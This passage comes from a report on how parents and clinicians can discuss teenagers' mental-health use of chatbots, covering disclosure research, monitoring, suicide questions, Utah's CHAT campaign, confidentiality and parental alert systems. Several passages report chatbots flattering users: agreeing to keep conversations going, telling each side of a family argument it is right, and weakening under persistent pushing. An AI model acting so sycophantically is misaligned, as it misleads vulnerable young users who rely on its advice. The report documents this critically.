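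Some evidence suggests that questions can also backfire. *The Swedish longitudinal Gothenland Millennium Cohort for studying wellbeing* summarizes research on a large group of Swedish adolescents, which found that parents' questions did not protect them the way their own disclosure did. Questions could make things worse for some, especially those with adventurous temperaments or poor relationships with their parents. Part of this may be because parents ask more when they are already worried. Still, a parent who rarely talks with their child probably shouldn't start by asking about ChatGPT.

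These studies give modest support to asking, but less to the way clinicians suggest doing it. Solicitation measures count parents' questions without recording whether they asked about friends first, used open questions, or sounded cross. Thatcher's "don't lecture" fits the finding about overcontrolled adolescents, but that finding concerns how controlling parents seemed in general, which is much broader than whether they gave a single lecture.

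### How a parent takes the answer

Moore, Kelly and Dvir think many teenagers are relieved when a parent will talk openly about their asking chatbots for mental health advice, instead of dismissing the subject or banning chatbots. Schlozman's hospital system warns that young people often hide their chatbot use out of shame, and that they may have turned to the chatbot because it seemed nonjudgmental. Both claims imply that a parent's reaction will affect whether the child confides in them again.

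The claim is plausible, and several findings fit it. *Social Media Use and Monitoring for Adolescents With Depression* notes that teenagers commonly keep secrets when they expect bad consequences. A mother's reaction to the first disclosure is presumably good evidence of how she will react to the second. The self-injuring teenagers whom Ramirez and colleagues interviewed feared a bad reaction.

*Assessing elements of a family approach to reduce adolescent drinking frequency* followed adolescents from year to year and tested what predicted how much they told their parents. Attachment to parents had a small association with it (β = 0.15), and parental control had almost none (β = 0.02), where β measures the strength of a link and zero means no link. A warm relationship makes openness only somewhat more likely.

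In the same study, adolescents who drank monthly told their parents less the following year than those who didn't drink (β = −0.15), so those with the most to tell may be the least likely to volunteer it. Adolescents who told their parents more reported slightly more parental control a year later (β = 0.07). If telling them more led to the extra control, teenagers who worry that honesty will bring new rules are sometimes right, though some may not mind the rules.

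None of this evidence isolates the effect of a parent's reaction to a single disclosure. An experiment would be hard because it would be unethical to assign parents to react badly. A study could instead ask teenagers how a parent responded when they first mentioned a chatbot, then check a few months later how much they were still telling that parent.

For now, the advice to react calmly has little downside, because a parent who listens first can still set a rule later. Taking the phone away immediately may stop the child from telling the rest of the story.

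### Using a chatbot together

William Leever, a pediatric psychologist at Nationwide Children's Hospital in Ohio, recommends what he calls co-prompting, in which a parent and teenager question a chatbot together and then interpret and check its answers. Leever told Krueger he worries that chatbots mimic empathy so well that teenagers feel understood by what are "just pattern recognition robots." Checking some answers with a parent should make the mimicry easier to spot.

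The Kids Mental Health Foundation, where Leever also works, suggests that parents ask the child "Does this answer sound right?" and "What might be missing from this response?", and show how the chatbot agrees with the user to keep the conversation going. Leana Wen, an emergency physician interviewed in Hetter's CNN article *For better or worse, young people are turning to AI chatbots*, suggests asking different chatbots the same question. A family could also describe one of its arguments to a chatbot twice, first from the teenager's side and then from the parent's. If the chatbot tells each of them that they were right, the family will have seen its sycophancy firsthand.

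Moore, Kelly and Dvir think teenagers should understand that chatbots predict replies from patterns, don't know the person they are talking to, and can invent things and state them with great confidence. They also list privacy. Co-prompting could teach most of this, but privacy is harder to demonstrate that way.

There is little published evidence for co-prompting, though it sounds sensible. The Kids Mental Health Foundation's reference list has one paper on families using media together, and it presents a scale for measuring this with children aged one to five. Using media with a child that young is very different from asking Gemini about panic attacks with a 16-year-old.

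A good session could also mislead the parent. Few teenagers will type the same things in front of a parent that they type alone at night, so the parent may see only homework questions and mild worries. The chatbot may also behave better than usual, since the chatbots that Mock and colleagues tested did worse when a simulated teenager kept pushing, and a polite ten-minute demonstration involves little pushing. Parents may also miss the chatbot's mistakes, because recognizing bad advice about depression takes some knowledge of depression.

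Co-prompting therefore seems better for teaching a teenager to doubt a chatbot than for finding out how the teenager uses it. It may also make the subject easier to bring up again. Hardly any parents seem to try co-prompting, judging by the Reddit posts that Berkane and colleagues analyzed.

### Limits and checking devices

Clinicians differ most on how much parents should restrict and monitor their children. Jennifer Katzenstein, a pediatric psychologist, said in Johns Hopkins All Children's Hospital's *Kids Turning to Chatbot Therapy* (2025) that she regularly checks her son's devices. She thinks parents should know which sites their children use and what questions they ask online until the children are older and more independent. She says software can help, but "the relationship and regular check-ins matter most."

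The American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry, which represents more than 11,000 psychiatrists, gives stricter advice. Its *AI Chatbots* (2026) says companion chatbots are not safe for children and that parents should strongly consider restricting or removing them. It tells parents to monitor their children's online activity, and to supervise children with depression or other mental health problems more closely.

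| Adviser | Limits on use | Finding out what the child does |
|---|---|---|
| AACAP | Restrict or remove companion chatbots, set clear rules | Monitor online activity, especially if the child is depressed |
| Katzenstein | Set clear expectations about trusting online advice | Check devices, especially for younger children, and talk regularly |
| Leever | Set boundaries | Supervise by using the chatbot together |
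| Moore, Kelly and Dvir | Limit late-night use, agree not to use chatbots in a crisis | Ask open questions and check in regularly |
| Schlozman | No general limit | Ask out of curiosity and watch for warning signs |

Some of the disagreement is about different products. AACAP writes about companion chatbots, although it blurs the boundary by including help with schoolwork among their uses. Moore, Kelly and Dvir are mostly concerned with general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT. A parent could remove a companion app and leave ChatGPT alone without going against either set of advice. The child's age, which Katzenstein's advice explicitly takes into account, explains some of the remaining disagreement. In many homes it is normal for parents to check a 12-year-old's phone, but a 20-year-old at college can refuse. Users aged 18 to 21 made up a large part of the survey's total.

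There is still disagreement about whether parents should check a 15-year-old's chat logs. The best argument for checking is that a silent teenager may be in danger, and a log could reveal it when nothing else would. Sophie Rottenberg's log contained what she had told nobody else. A teenager who knows a parent might look could also be more careful, as Aks and colleagues argue about monitoring in general.

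The argument against checking is that it may make teenagers less open with their parents, who mostly depend on that openness. The eight-country study found that adolescents who felt overcontrolled later disclosed less, and a teenager who discovers that a parent has been secretly reading his chats is likely to feel that way. He can also delete the chats or use another app. In the drinking study, control did little to predict either more or less disclosure, so occasional checks that the teenager knows about may do no great harm.

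AACAP's distinction between teenagers seems right, though the fact sheet cites no study for it. Reading the chats of a teenager with serious depression or a history of self-harm may be worth some lost trust, because it could reveal a crisis. If a teenager seems well, reading the chats would probably add little to asking about them. In either case, it seems better to tell the teenager about the checks, since a parent who checks secretly and finds something alarming must either admit to looking or pretend not to know.

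NBC Palm Springs' *New JAMA Pediatrics Study Reveals One in Five Teens Use AI Chatbots* reports that experts advise against strict bans because parents can't enforce them and they might drive teenagers to use chatbots in total secrecy. The report cites no study to support this prediction, but chatbots are now built into so many apps that a complete ban would be very difficult to enforce.

Moore, Kelly and Dvir propose narrower limits. They want less chatbot use late at night, when teenagers may be more emotionally vulnerable, and they say chatbots tend to become less safe over a long conversation. But their article opens with an imaginary girl who can't sleep at 2 a.m., talks to a chatbot for 20 minutes and calms down enough to fall asleep. Their limit would have stopped that conversation too. They offer substitutes, including journaling, breathing exercises and a trusted person to turn to,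 and whether the limit helps her presumably depends on whether she would use them.

The three clinicians' proposed agreement not to use chatbots in a crisis is better supported, because chatbots often miss indirect signs of suicide risk. The clinicians would also have the family review in advance how to reach a friend, a parent, a school counselor or 988. Without that step, the agreement would be dangerous, because a teenager who would otherwise tell no one needs somewhere else to go.

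Parents who prefer not to check devices can still watch for warning signs. The clinicians' lists include spending more and more time with a chatbot, withdrawing from friends and family, and becoming distressed without access to the chatbot. Secretive use is a reason for more concern on the Vermont list. But most users of any kind had told no one, so deleting chats or lying about them is a stronger warning sign than never having mentioned using a chatbot. The experts Czopek (2025) interviewed saw a possible reason to involve a mental health professional when a child routinely relies on chatbots and is also withdrawing from people and activities.

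### Asking directly about suicide

Michael Staley, who coordinates suicide prevention research for Utah's medical examiner, urges parents to ask their children about suicide, even though many fear that asking will put the idea into a child's head. Deseret News describes the research behind his advice, in which staff interviewed relatives and friends of young people who had died by suicide in Utah between 2016 and 2019. Of the 203 families the researchers invited, 108 took part.

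Parents had often noticed that their child was changing. Some didn't know how to ask about it, and others, Staley says, "talked themselves out of the worst-case scenario." Waiting for the young person to speak first would usually have failed, because only about one in 14 had ever asked for help or called a crisis line, although they knew such lines existed. Having a trusted person was not enough either, since more than 90% had someone they could count on in a crisis, according to the people closest to them.

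These interviews can't show that asking would have saved anyone. They covered only young people who had died, and relatives were recalling, years later, events they now understood differently. The interviews also can't show whether asking does harm.

Staley argues that asking lets relatives tell the young person how much they matter and start looking for help. Staying silent is risky, so a worried parent should ask.

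Staley suggests asking in plain words, such as "Have you thought of suicide?" If the answer is yes, he says, parents should not "freak out," because that would escalate the situation. He proposes replying, "Thanks for telling me that. That probably took a lot of bravery."

### A conversation that follows the advice

In this invented example, a father mentions at dinner a survey he read about, in which one in five young people had asked a chatbot for advice when they were sad or stressed. He asks his 15-year-old daughter whether her friends do that. She says one of them asks ChatGPT about everything, including boys. He asks what the friend likes about it, and she says it never gets tired of her friend. He laughs, says he can see the appeal, and lets the conversation move on.

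Two nights later she comes into his room as he is about to go to sleep. She says she sometimes uses the chatbot too, when she can't stop thinking about school. He is tempted to tell her that chatbots make things up, but instead he asks what its best advice was and whether she has ever felt worse afterwards. She says it told her to make a list, which helped, but it also keeps telling her she is right about her teacher, and she isn't sure she is. He says that sounds like a good thing to be unsure about, and offers to try the same question with her on another chatbot at the weekend. Before she leaves, he asks how school has been, since that was the original problem.

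If she had said that she sometimes told the chatbot she didn't want to be here anymore, he should have stopped asking about the chatbot and asked her directly whether she was thinking about suicide. If she said yes, he should have thanked her for telling him and said that he was going to help her. He should not have promised to keep it secret, but he could have promised to let her know who he was going to tell.

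He would then stay with her. Deseret News lists these steps for helping a person in crisis: stay with them, remove anything they could use to harm themselves, call 988 or text a crisis line, and seek help from a professional or an emergency room. He could call 988 with her beside him, but if she were in immediate danger, he should call 911. If she said she had no thoughts of suicide but still seemed hopeless, he would arrange an appointment with a doctor or therapist and ask her again soon, because one "no" late at night doesn't rule out suicidal thoughts.

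He would wait until she was safe before considering whether she should keep using the chatbot. The question would matter then because her family and doctor would want to know what the chatbot had told her.

### Utah's CHAT campaign

Utah's Department of Health and Human Services launched a statewide campaign to get parents and teenagers talking, CHAT: Family Connection for Healthy Futures, in December 2025, according to Check Your Health's *CHAT* (2025). The idea came from Douglas Welton, a state representative and high school teacher who, Deseret News (2026) reports, had seen the effects of family communication and of its absence in his work. The campaign advertised on billboards, trains and buses, and sent a green couch around the state with a backdrop of conversation prompts.

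CHAT is about family conversation in general. Its tips for parents don't mention chatbots, but they overlap with Thatcher's advice. The Utah Department of Health and Human Services' *Family Connection for Healthy Futures* recommends spending 10 to 15 minutes a day alone with each child and letting the child choose what to do. It also advises parents to put their phones away, ask open-ended questions and repeat back what they hear. The department's early plan for the campaign also suggested letting a teenager pick the music in the car.

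The plan's sample scripts do not always follow its tips. One script recommends "Are you feeling anxious?" over "What's wrong with you?" on the grounds that the latter puts teenagers on the defensive. The recommended question is kinder, but it is closed, so a teenager can simply answer no. It might still suit teenagers who struggle to name what they feel, a problem that Utah DHHS's *Educational resources* describes.

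Aimee Winder Newton, who directs the state's Office of Families, bases her advice about timing on her own teenagers. They were usually ready to talk just as she was ready to sleep, and she sometimes had to pinch herself to stay alert when they sat down on the end of her bed. The dinner table that Thatcher mentions may be a good place to bring up the survey, but a teenager may choose to answer at another time.

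According to the campaign's resources page, young people in Utah who have a family meal at least once a week are 45% less likely than others to feel depressed, 70% less likely to vape and 54% less likely to consider suicide. FOX 13's *Utah launches "CHAT" campaign to help parents strengthen communication with kids* reports the same percentages for one family dinner a week, but Deseret News reports them for at least one meal a day. All three percentages are unlikely to be the same for weekly and daily meals.

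Under the weekly version, which the state itself publishes, the figures would compare nearly all families with the few who never eat together, since most presumably share at least one meal a week. Those few may differ in many other ways. The parents may work nights, for example, or the teenager may have stopped speaking to them. Depression may also lead a teenager to avoid family meals. The state gives no study design, and the percentages can't show that dinner prevents depression, but one of the draft advertisements claimed that making time for dinner "reduces risks of teen depression."

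The plan set aside $250,000 for the launch, including $100,000 for paid media, and the campaign was due to run through April 2026. Lawmakers liked the campaign enough to add some money. A second phase will probably encourage adults to put their own phones away.

Nobody yet knows whether the campaign worked. The state surveyed parents before the launch and plans to survey them again, but as of June 2026 it had reported no follow-up results. Even a clear improvement would be hard to attribute to the campaign. It covered the whole state, so there is no similar group of Utah families without it to compare against, and students' mental health was already improving before the launch.

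The parents' answers also have little room to improve, since 93% already believed before the campaign that their children felt comfortable expressing their feelings. If CHAT helped some of them realize they had been too optimistic, that figure would fall even though the campaign had worked. The share who had discussed feelings in their three most recent conversations would be a much better measure, because it is based on what parents say they did and, at 5%, has plenty of room to rise.

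Utah's official goal is for 10% more students in grades 9 to 12 to report three positive childhood experiences by 2029: having a caring adult with whom they can discuss feelings, having a friend to confide in, and feeling close to people at school. Only the first necessarily involves an adult, who need not be a parent. Utah could therefore meet the goal by making schools friendlier, even if families talked no more than before.

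The state plans to add questions to its student survey about whether teenagers can talk to an adult, which is closer to what the campaign is meant to change. But the campaign will have run for months before students first answer them, so the state will have no baseline unless an earlier survey included similar questions.

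## Asking about chatbots in the clinic

Doctors and therapists can also ask young people about chatbots, often without a parent in the room. Jonathan Cantor, the RAND researcher, is quoted in TechTarget urging adults to start conversations about chatbot use. Some healthcare organizations already ask patients whether and how they use AI.

Young people who had recently spoken with a physician about their mental health were more likely to ask chatbots for mental health advice (adjusted odds ratio 1.89), so clinicians can reach many users. If a fifth of all young people had such a conversation, which is about the share who reported counseling, then roughly three in ten users did, or 2.4 million people. The other seven in ten might still see a doctor for a check-up or a sore throat, so if only psychiatrists and therapists asked about chatbots, they would miss most users.

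### What patients tell their therapists

The Belgian student survey, *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, gives the most direct figure on whether patients mention chatbots to a therapist. Between October 2025 and March 2026, 181 applied psychology students at one university college agreed to take part, and 73 of them had used a chatbot for mental health support. Of these 73, 42 were or had been in psychological treatment, and 35 of the 42 (83.3%) had not told their therapist or counselor about the chatbot.

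Half of the 42 had already finished treatment, and some of them may have stopped seeing a therapist before they ever asked ChatGPT about their feelings, in which case they would have had nothing to tell. The researchers give no separate figure for the 21 students still in treatment, but at least two-thirds of them had not told their therapist. In all, 35 students had said nothing, and even if those included all 21 former patients, the other 14 were still in treatment.

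The researchers also surveyed 276 members of the public who used chatbots this way, with an average age of 45, and this time separated current patients from former ones. Of the 111 people in treatment, 64% had not told their therapist, compared with 88.4% of former patients. The students' 83.3% is therefore probably too high an estimate for current patients.

With only 42 people, chance alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 69% to 92%. A bigger problem is that the students were all volunteers from a single program and at least 18 years old. Studying psychology could also have made them more willing than most to discuss their therapy, or more embarrassed about using a chatbot. The survey had no questions about why they hadn't told their therapist or whether the therapist had ever asked. It is good evidence that patients often don't bring up chatbots, but it can't be used to estimate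 how common this is among American 15-year-olds.

The American Psychological Association's *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals* describes a survey of more than 1,200 psychologists, over three-quarters of whom said their patients discussed AI in therapy. That can be true even if most patients who use chatbots don't tell their therapist, because a psychologist has many patients and needs to hear about it from only one. If one chatbot user in six tells their therapist, as in the Belgian student sample, a psychologist with eight such patients has a 77% chance of hearing about it from at least one (1 − (5/6)⁸), even though most of the eight say nothing.

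Sentio, which trains therapists, reports that most patients in its research did not mention AI unless asked. Some were ashamed, but more often it hadn't occurred to them that a therapist would want to know. If the same is true of teenagers, simply asking might be enough to get many of them to mention it.

### What professional bodies recommend

Professional bodies mostly agree that clinicians should raise the subject themselves and treat it as routine. A clinician asked the American Academy of Pediatrics whether to tell families, especially those with children under 15, to avoid chatbots altogether. In June 2026 the Academy replied that this was probably unrealistic, and recommended asking about AI at intake and at check-ins, as a doctor would ask about social media or sleep.

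A month earlier, Mount Sinai's *Children and AI Friends* (2026) had suggested that pediatricians ask two questions short enough for an ordinary visit: "Do you ever talk to AI? What do you talk about?" From the answers, the doctor learns whether the child uses it for schoolwork, fun, company or emotional guidance.

Kelly, Logan and colleagues recommend more than a single question in *Tips for Clinicians to Help Manage Adolescent AI Chatbot Use* (April 2026). They want clinicians to keep monitoring a teenager's chatbot use, teach the difference between a chatbot and therapy, prepare for a crisis and involve parents or caregivers.

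Saba and Weeks (2026) argue in *Patients use AI-clinicians should ask how* that psychiatrists should ask patients how they use AI. Shaddy Saba, a social work professor at New York University, compares this to asking about diet, exercise or alcohol. In Michigan Public's *'How are you using AI?'* (2026), he suggests telling patients that many people now use tools like ChatGPT for emotional support, then asking, "Is that the case for you?"

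The oldest of these recommendations dates from November 2025, when the American Psychological Association published its *Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots and Wellness Applications*. The association told clinicians to ask patients about chatbot use proactively and to keep reviewing any advice they had received from a chatbot. It also urged patients to tell their clinicians which tools they use.

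The advisers differ on wording. Mount Sinai's first question is close to "Do you talk to chatbots?", which clinicians at UMass Chan thought some teenagers would find judgmental. Saba's version makes it easier to say yes, because the patient has just heard that the habit is common. But a boy who asked Gemini about test nerves may not call that "emotional support." Mount Sinai's follow-up, "What do you talk about?", might prompt him to mention it. A doctor could combine the two by saying that many people use chatbots and then asking what this patient uses them for.

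Some clinicians may prefer to put the question on a form. Cami Winkelspecht, a psychologist in Delaware who mainly treats children and adolescents, told Michigan Public that she was considering adding AI to her intake questions. A form makes the question hard to forget, but a 13-year-old may fill it in with a parent reading along. The answer would be more believable if the clinician also asked the child alone.

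### What a clinician does with the answer

Clinicians find it easier to ask about chatbots than to know what to ask next. In *How to Talk to Patients About Their AI Use*, John Torous writes that his team sent more than 100 mental health clinicians an invented case. The patient, a man with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and anxiety, has stopped going to support groups that had helped him and now spends several hours a night with a chatbot that "understands me better than anyone." Most of the clinicians responded with curiosity, but many didn't ask basic questions about how much he used the chatbot and when.

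Torous, a psychiatrist at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, suggests asking how often and at what hours the patient uses the chatbot, what they discuss with it, how they feel afterwards, whether it has replaced something that used to help, and which chatbot it is. *How to Counsel Patients About Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a guide for primary care and psychiatry, starts instead with what the patient wants from the chatbot. That may be the better opening for a pediatrician with only a few minutes.

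The answers in this table are invented. The responses combine the published advice with ordinary clinical practice.

| What the patient says | What the clinician does next |
|---|---|
| "I don't use it for that." | Accepts the answer and asks again at a later check-up |
| "It calmed me down before a test." | Asks what helped and whether any reply made things worse, then explains the chatbot's limits |
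| "I talk to it between our sessions." | Agrees on uses that fit the treatment and reviews the advice it has given |
| "I'm on it for hours every night." | Asks what it has replaced and who else the patient can talk to |
| "I told it I didn't want to be alive." | Asks directly about suicide and deals with safety before discussing the chatbot |

The last answer is the strongest reason to ask. Tom Insel, a former director of the National Institute of Mental Health, told Michigan Public that people often tell chatbots what they can't tell anyone else for fear of judgment, and that this may include suicidal thoughts they have kept from a therapist. Sophie Rottenberg told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts she had kept from her therapist. Nobody can know whether she would have answered truthfully if her therapist had asked about ChatGPT, but that question might have been easier to answer than one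 about suicide.

The right response also depends on the diagnosis. Hearing that a chatbot calms a teenager down is usually good news, but it may be a warning sign if the teenager has OCD. Torous notes that repeated reassurance can relieve an obsession for the moment but strengthen the need for reassurance over time. A teenager with depression may repeatedly go over the same bleak thoughts with a chatbot that never changes the subject. For a patient with an eating disorder, the danger is that a chatbot will agree with distorted beliefs about food. Clinicians base these concerns on how the illnesses work, and Torous cites no data on how often these problems occur.

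Clinicians need not discourage every chatbot use that a patient reports. The American Psychological Association gives the example of a socially anxious patient who rehearses introductions with a chatbot, as long as the patient then tries them with people. Insel thinks a chatbot could help patients decide what to bring up at their next session, though he also calls confiding in one "the opposite of therapy" because chatbots are sycophantic.

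Torous would also ask whether the patient is willing to share a transcript. Saba calls such conversations a potential "treasure trove of information," and they would show a therapist more than a patient's summary does. But a teenager may have written them believing nobody else would read them, so the clinician should make it easy to refuse.

A worrying answer is only useful if the clinic can act on it. In Utah, the Huntsman Mental Health Institute has placed 35 behavioral health specialists in 15 clinics across six counties, according to KSL NewsRadio's *New programs show promise in teen mental health crisis* (2026). When a patient in one of these clinics reports stress, anxiety or depression, the doctor can immediately bring in a specialist for a 30-minute conversation. Pediatricians elsewhere can phone a psychiatrist for advice.

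Many families around Salt Lake City now wait one to two months for a therapist, down from four to six months in 2022, and the wait is longer in rural areas. A teenager who has just told her doctor that she asks ChatGPT for advice will probably keep using it while she waits. So besides recommending a therapist, the doctor should discuss how to use it during that time and whom to contact if she gets worse.

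### What stays between a teenager and a clinician

A teenager whose clinician asks about chatbots may reasonably want to know who will hear the answer. In MGH Clay Center's *Adventures in AI Therapy*, a child psychiatrist points out that therapy with teenagers has several exceptions to confidentiality, such as danger to the patient or others. Parents also choose the therapist, consent to treatment and talk with the therapist, but they may play no part in what a child tells a chatbot.

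Clinicians usually see adolescents alone for part of a visit and keep ordinary disclosures confidential. They would not normally call a parent because a patient had asked a chatbot about exam nerves, a breakup or a quarrel at home. They would call about a plan to attempt suicide, and they must report suspected abuse to the authorities. Other cases are harder, such as that of a girl who sometimes wishes she could disappear but has no intention of hurting herself. The clinician then has to judge how serious the danger is and whether telling her parents would reduce it.

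Under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, a parent who consents to a child's treatment generally has the right to see the child's medical record. The main exceptions are when state law lets the minor consent alone and when the parent has agreed that the clinician and child may keep things confidential.

States differ on when a minor can consent to therapy. California allows children 12 or over to consent to outpatient counseling if they are mature enough, while Utah generally requires a parent's consent before 18. A 15-year-old's privacy in Utah therefore depends heavily on what the parents and therapist agree at the start. Parents who want their child to speak freely can help by agreeing not to ask for details. Patients 18 or over can normally decide what their parents hear.

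A Utah teenager who doesn't want to ask a parent for an appointment can still reach a human counselor by text or chat through the state's SafeUT app. Michael Staley, the state's suicide prevention researcher, told KSL NewsRadio that young people are more likely to ask for help that way.

### Whether promising confidentiality helps

Experimental evidence from long before chatbots suggests that a promise of confidentiality makes adolescents somewhat more willing to talk. In *Influence of Physician Confidentiality Assurances*, Ford, Millstein and colleagues (1997) randomly assigned 562 California high school students to hear one of three versions of a recorded doctor's visit. The doctor promised complete confidentiality, promised it with exceptions, or didn't mention it.

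Of the students who heard either promise, 46.5% were willing to tell that doctor about sensitive subjects, including mental health, compared with 39% of those who heard no promise. The effect on future visits was larger, as 67% were willing to see the doctor again after a promise and 53% were willing without one.

Of the students promised complete confidentiality, 72% were willing to return, compared with 62% of those promised limited confidentiality. But no clinician can honestly promise a teenager complete confidentiality, so the realistic gain is the 9 percentage points between no promise and a limited one. Even with a promise, more than half of the students would not have discussed sensitive subjects, so some stay silent for reasons that a doctor's assurance doesn't remove.

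The students were also judging a stranger on a tape and predicting their own behavior. A real patient might trust a familiar pediatrician more, or might worry more because the pediatrician knows her mother. The experiment did not involve chatbots, and a teenager can now compare the doctor's limited promise of confidentiality with an app that seems to have no such limits.

Therapists should explain confidentiality, which takes a minute, before they ask about chatbots. A boy who describes his late-night chats and only then learns that the therapist must call his father has good reason to say less next time. If the therapist does have to call, she can tell the boy first, explain what she plans to say, and ask whether he would like to be there or tell his father himself.

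## Alerts that tell parents automatically

A parental alert can reach parents even when a teenager doesn't choose to talk and no adult thinks to ask. OpenAI introduced such alerts in September 2025, a month after Adam Raine's family sued it, and Meta followed in July 2026. Google appears to be developing its own alerts.

Companies send these alerts only for signs of serious danger. A father will not get one if his daughter asks ChatGPT about exam nerves, so alerts would not inform parents in most of the cases in the RAND-led survey where young people told no one. The alerts also stop when a user turns 18, and people aged 18 to 21 made up roughly half of the users in the survey. OpenAI offers adults an optional feature called Trusted Contact, which lets them choose one person whom OpenAI may notify about a serious suicide concern.

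### How an alert reaches a parent

OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* describes how the company's alert system works. A parent and a teenager first link their accounts. Either can send the invitation, and the other has to accept it. A teenager can link to only one parent at a time, so if the parents live apart, one of them will hear nothing from OpenAI. The teenager can end the link at any time, but OpenAI then notifies the parent.

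No alert goes out unless the parent's and teenager's accounts are linked, whatever the teenager writes. In August 2026, Torney and Radesky wrote in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that they did not know how many families had linked accounts. They also wrote that parental controls don't help most families, because people don't understand or adopt them.

OpenAI also has to know that the user is a teenager. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), anyone who gives an age from 13 to 17, or whom its software estimates to be under 18, automatically gets the teenage version. That version has extra content safeguards, but it can't alert a parent who hasn't linked an account. Engadget's *How to set up ChatGPT's parental controls to protect your teen* explains that if OpenAI decides a linked teenager is now an adult, it notifies the parent and the teenager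 and unlinks their accounts. A mistaken decision can therefore end the alerts. A teenager can also open a second account with a false birth date.

Next, software looks for signs of danger in the teenager's chats. This is difficult partly because serious danger is rare. Suppose that 100,000 linked teenagers use ChatGPT in a given week and 500 of them are in serious danger. Software that catches 80% of those 500 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 400 teenagers correctly and 995 wrongly, so about seven flags in ten would be false alarms. The company could make the software less sensitive, but it would then miss more of the 500. (These numbers are invented, since OpenAI's account gives no error rates.)

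Trained reviewers check concerns about self-harm and disordered eating before OpenAI contacts anyone. They can remove many false alarms, but their review takes time and misses any conversation the software didn't flag. In July 2026, OpenAI also began notifying parents when it deactivates a teenager's account over conversations about violence (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off*). The review process for those cases may differ.

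Finally, the parent gets an email, text message or phone notification. It briefly describes the type of concern and may list sources of support, but it includes none of the conversation.

If any step fails, the parent hears nothing. If 20% of teenagers had a linked account, 80% of those used it for the conversation that mattered, and the software and reviewers together caught 60% of serious cases, alerts would go out for about 10% of teenagers in danger (0.2 × 0.8 × 0.6). Perfect detection would raise that only to 16%. These numbers are also invented, but if the real ones are similar, persuading more families to link accounts would help far more than improving the software.

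### What the four companies offer

| Company | Which parents can hear | What prompts a message | What the parent learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Those linked to a teenager's ChatGPT account | Serious self-harm concern, possible disordered eating, or an account closed over violence | The type of concern |
| Meta | Those who use Instagram's supervision tools | Signs of suicide or self-harm risk in a chat with Meta AI | That their teenager may be at risk, with advice on how to talk about it |
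| Google | Those who supervise a child under 13 | The child's first use of Gemini | That the child has started using it |
| Character.AI | Those whose teenager chooses to share a report | The end of each week | A summary of activity, without chat logs |

Meta's alerts resemble OpenAI's. Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations* (2026) explains that a dedicated AI system looks for references to self-harm, including subtle ones, and that people review every flagged chat while Meta improves its detection. If the teenager's intent is ambiguous, Meta alerts the parent. The alerts began in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, and Meta planned to offer them worldwide by the end of 2026. They build on Instagram's earlier alerts about teenagers who repeatedly search for terms related to suicide or self-harm. Those alerts also went only to parents enrolled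 in supervision (Ortutay, 2026).

ChatAI's *Meta Adds AI Monitoring Tools to Teen Accounts for Parents* reports that supervising parents can also see which topics a teenager has raised with Meta AI, even if the chatbot declined to answer. If the topics listed are specific enough, parents could learn of an ordinary chat about feelings, which would not trigger an alert.

Google's controls are much simpler. Its help page for parents of children under 13 explains how to turn Gemini on or off in Family Link, Google's parental control app, and warns that Gemini is "not a person to confide in." *Google could soon let you put your kids' Gemini chats on a timer* (Oberoi, 2026) calls this approach all or nothing and reports that Google seems to be developing daily time limits. As of November, Gemini had no way to report what a child had discussed, though Google appeared to be building self-harm alerts,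 according to *Gemini prepares to let parents know when kids discuss self-harm* (Schenck, 2026). On 1 December, *Ask Family Link makes managing parental controls easier* (Brooks, 2026) introduced Google's newest parental tool, an assistant that helps parents adjust settings and understand screen time.

Gemini directs users to a crisis hotline when a conversation suggests they may need one, according to KQED's *Google Updates Suicide, Self-Harm Safeguards in Gemini as AI Lawsuits Mount*, but the teenager still has to decide whether to call.

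Character.AI's Parental Insights tool sends parents a weekly email about a teenager's activity (Axios, *Character.AI launches tool for "parental insights"*, 2025), but only if the teenager chooses to share it (Waters, *Character.AI Rolls Out New Parental Insights Feature Amid Safety Concerns*, 2025). The company's safety pages still listed the tool in mid-2026 (ConductAtlas, *Character.AI Safety Center*, 2026). By then, Character.AI had ended open-ended chat for minors, so a teenager who still chats there is probably posing as an adult and is unlikely to send a parent the report.

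### The test of ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a collection of settings, instructions and filters within ordinary ChatGPT, on 18 August 2026. On 7 October, Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for anyone under 18. NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026) reports that most of the safeguards failed. However, ChatGPT did refuse explicit sexual role-play, and clinicians judged much of its advice in crisis conversations to be sound.

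Common Sense Media had been testing ChatGPT on teenage accounts since July, so it could run many of the same prompts before and after the launch. It used more than 4,000 prompts, about half of them after the launch.

For the main test of alerts, its testers opened more than a dozen new free accounts and linked each to a parent's account before starting to chat. They posed as four teenagers: a suicidal 14-year-old, a 13-year-old who injured herself, and two girls, aged 16 and 17, with eating disorders. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour. Each included explicit disclosures from the first few exchanges, but no parent account received an alert.

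OpenAI replied that the testers hadn't waited long enough, because a new link between accounts takes several hours to activate. It said this may have affected "the bulk" of the testing and made the findings inaccurate, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). Common Sense Media checked and found that some accounts had been linked for less than the three hours OpenAI specified and others for longer. It stood by its conclusion because the older links had produced no alerts either.

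The strength of that answer depends on how many accounts were past the three hours, which Common Sense Media does not give. If there were only three, getting no alerts would still be consistent with a system that catches up to 63% of such conversations, since that system would miss three in a row about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). If there were 13, the limit would be about 21%. The accounts still within the three hours can't show how well the detection works, but they do show that a family could link accounts and wrongly assume the alerts were on. OpenAI updated its help page about the delay only after the test.

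OpenAI's objection doesn't apply to the longer tests, which ran for weeks on two other linked accounts registered to 13-year-olds. The table shows the results.

| | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts sent | 990 | 450 |
| Prompts that psychiatrists judged to warrant a crisis resource | 541 | 251 |
| Alerts received | 2 | 2 |
| Delay | 3 hours and 3 days after the first crisis-level disclosure | Within an hour of testing on the topic |

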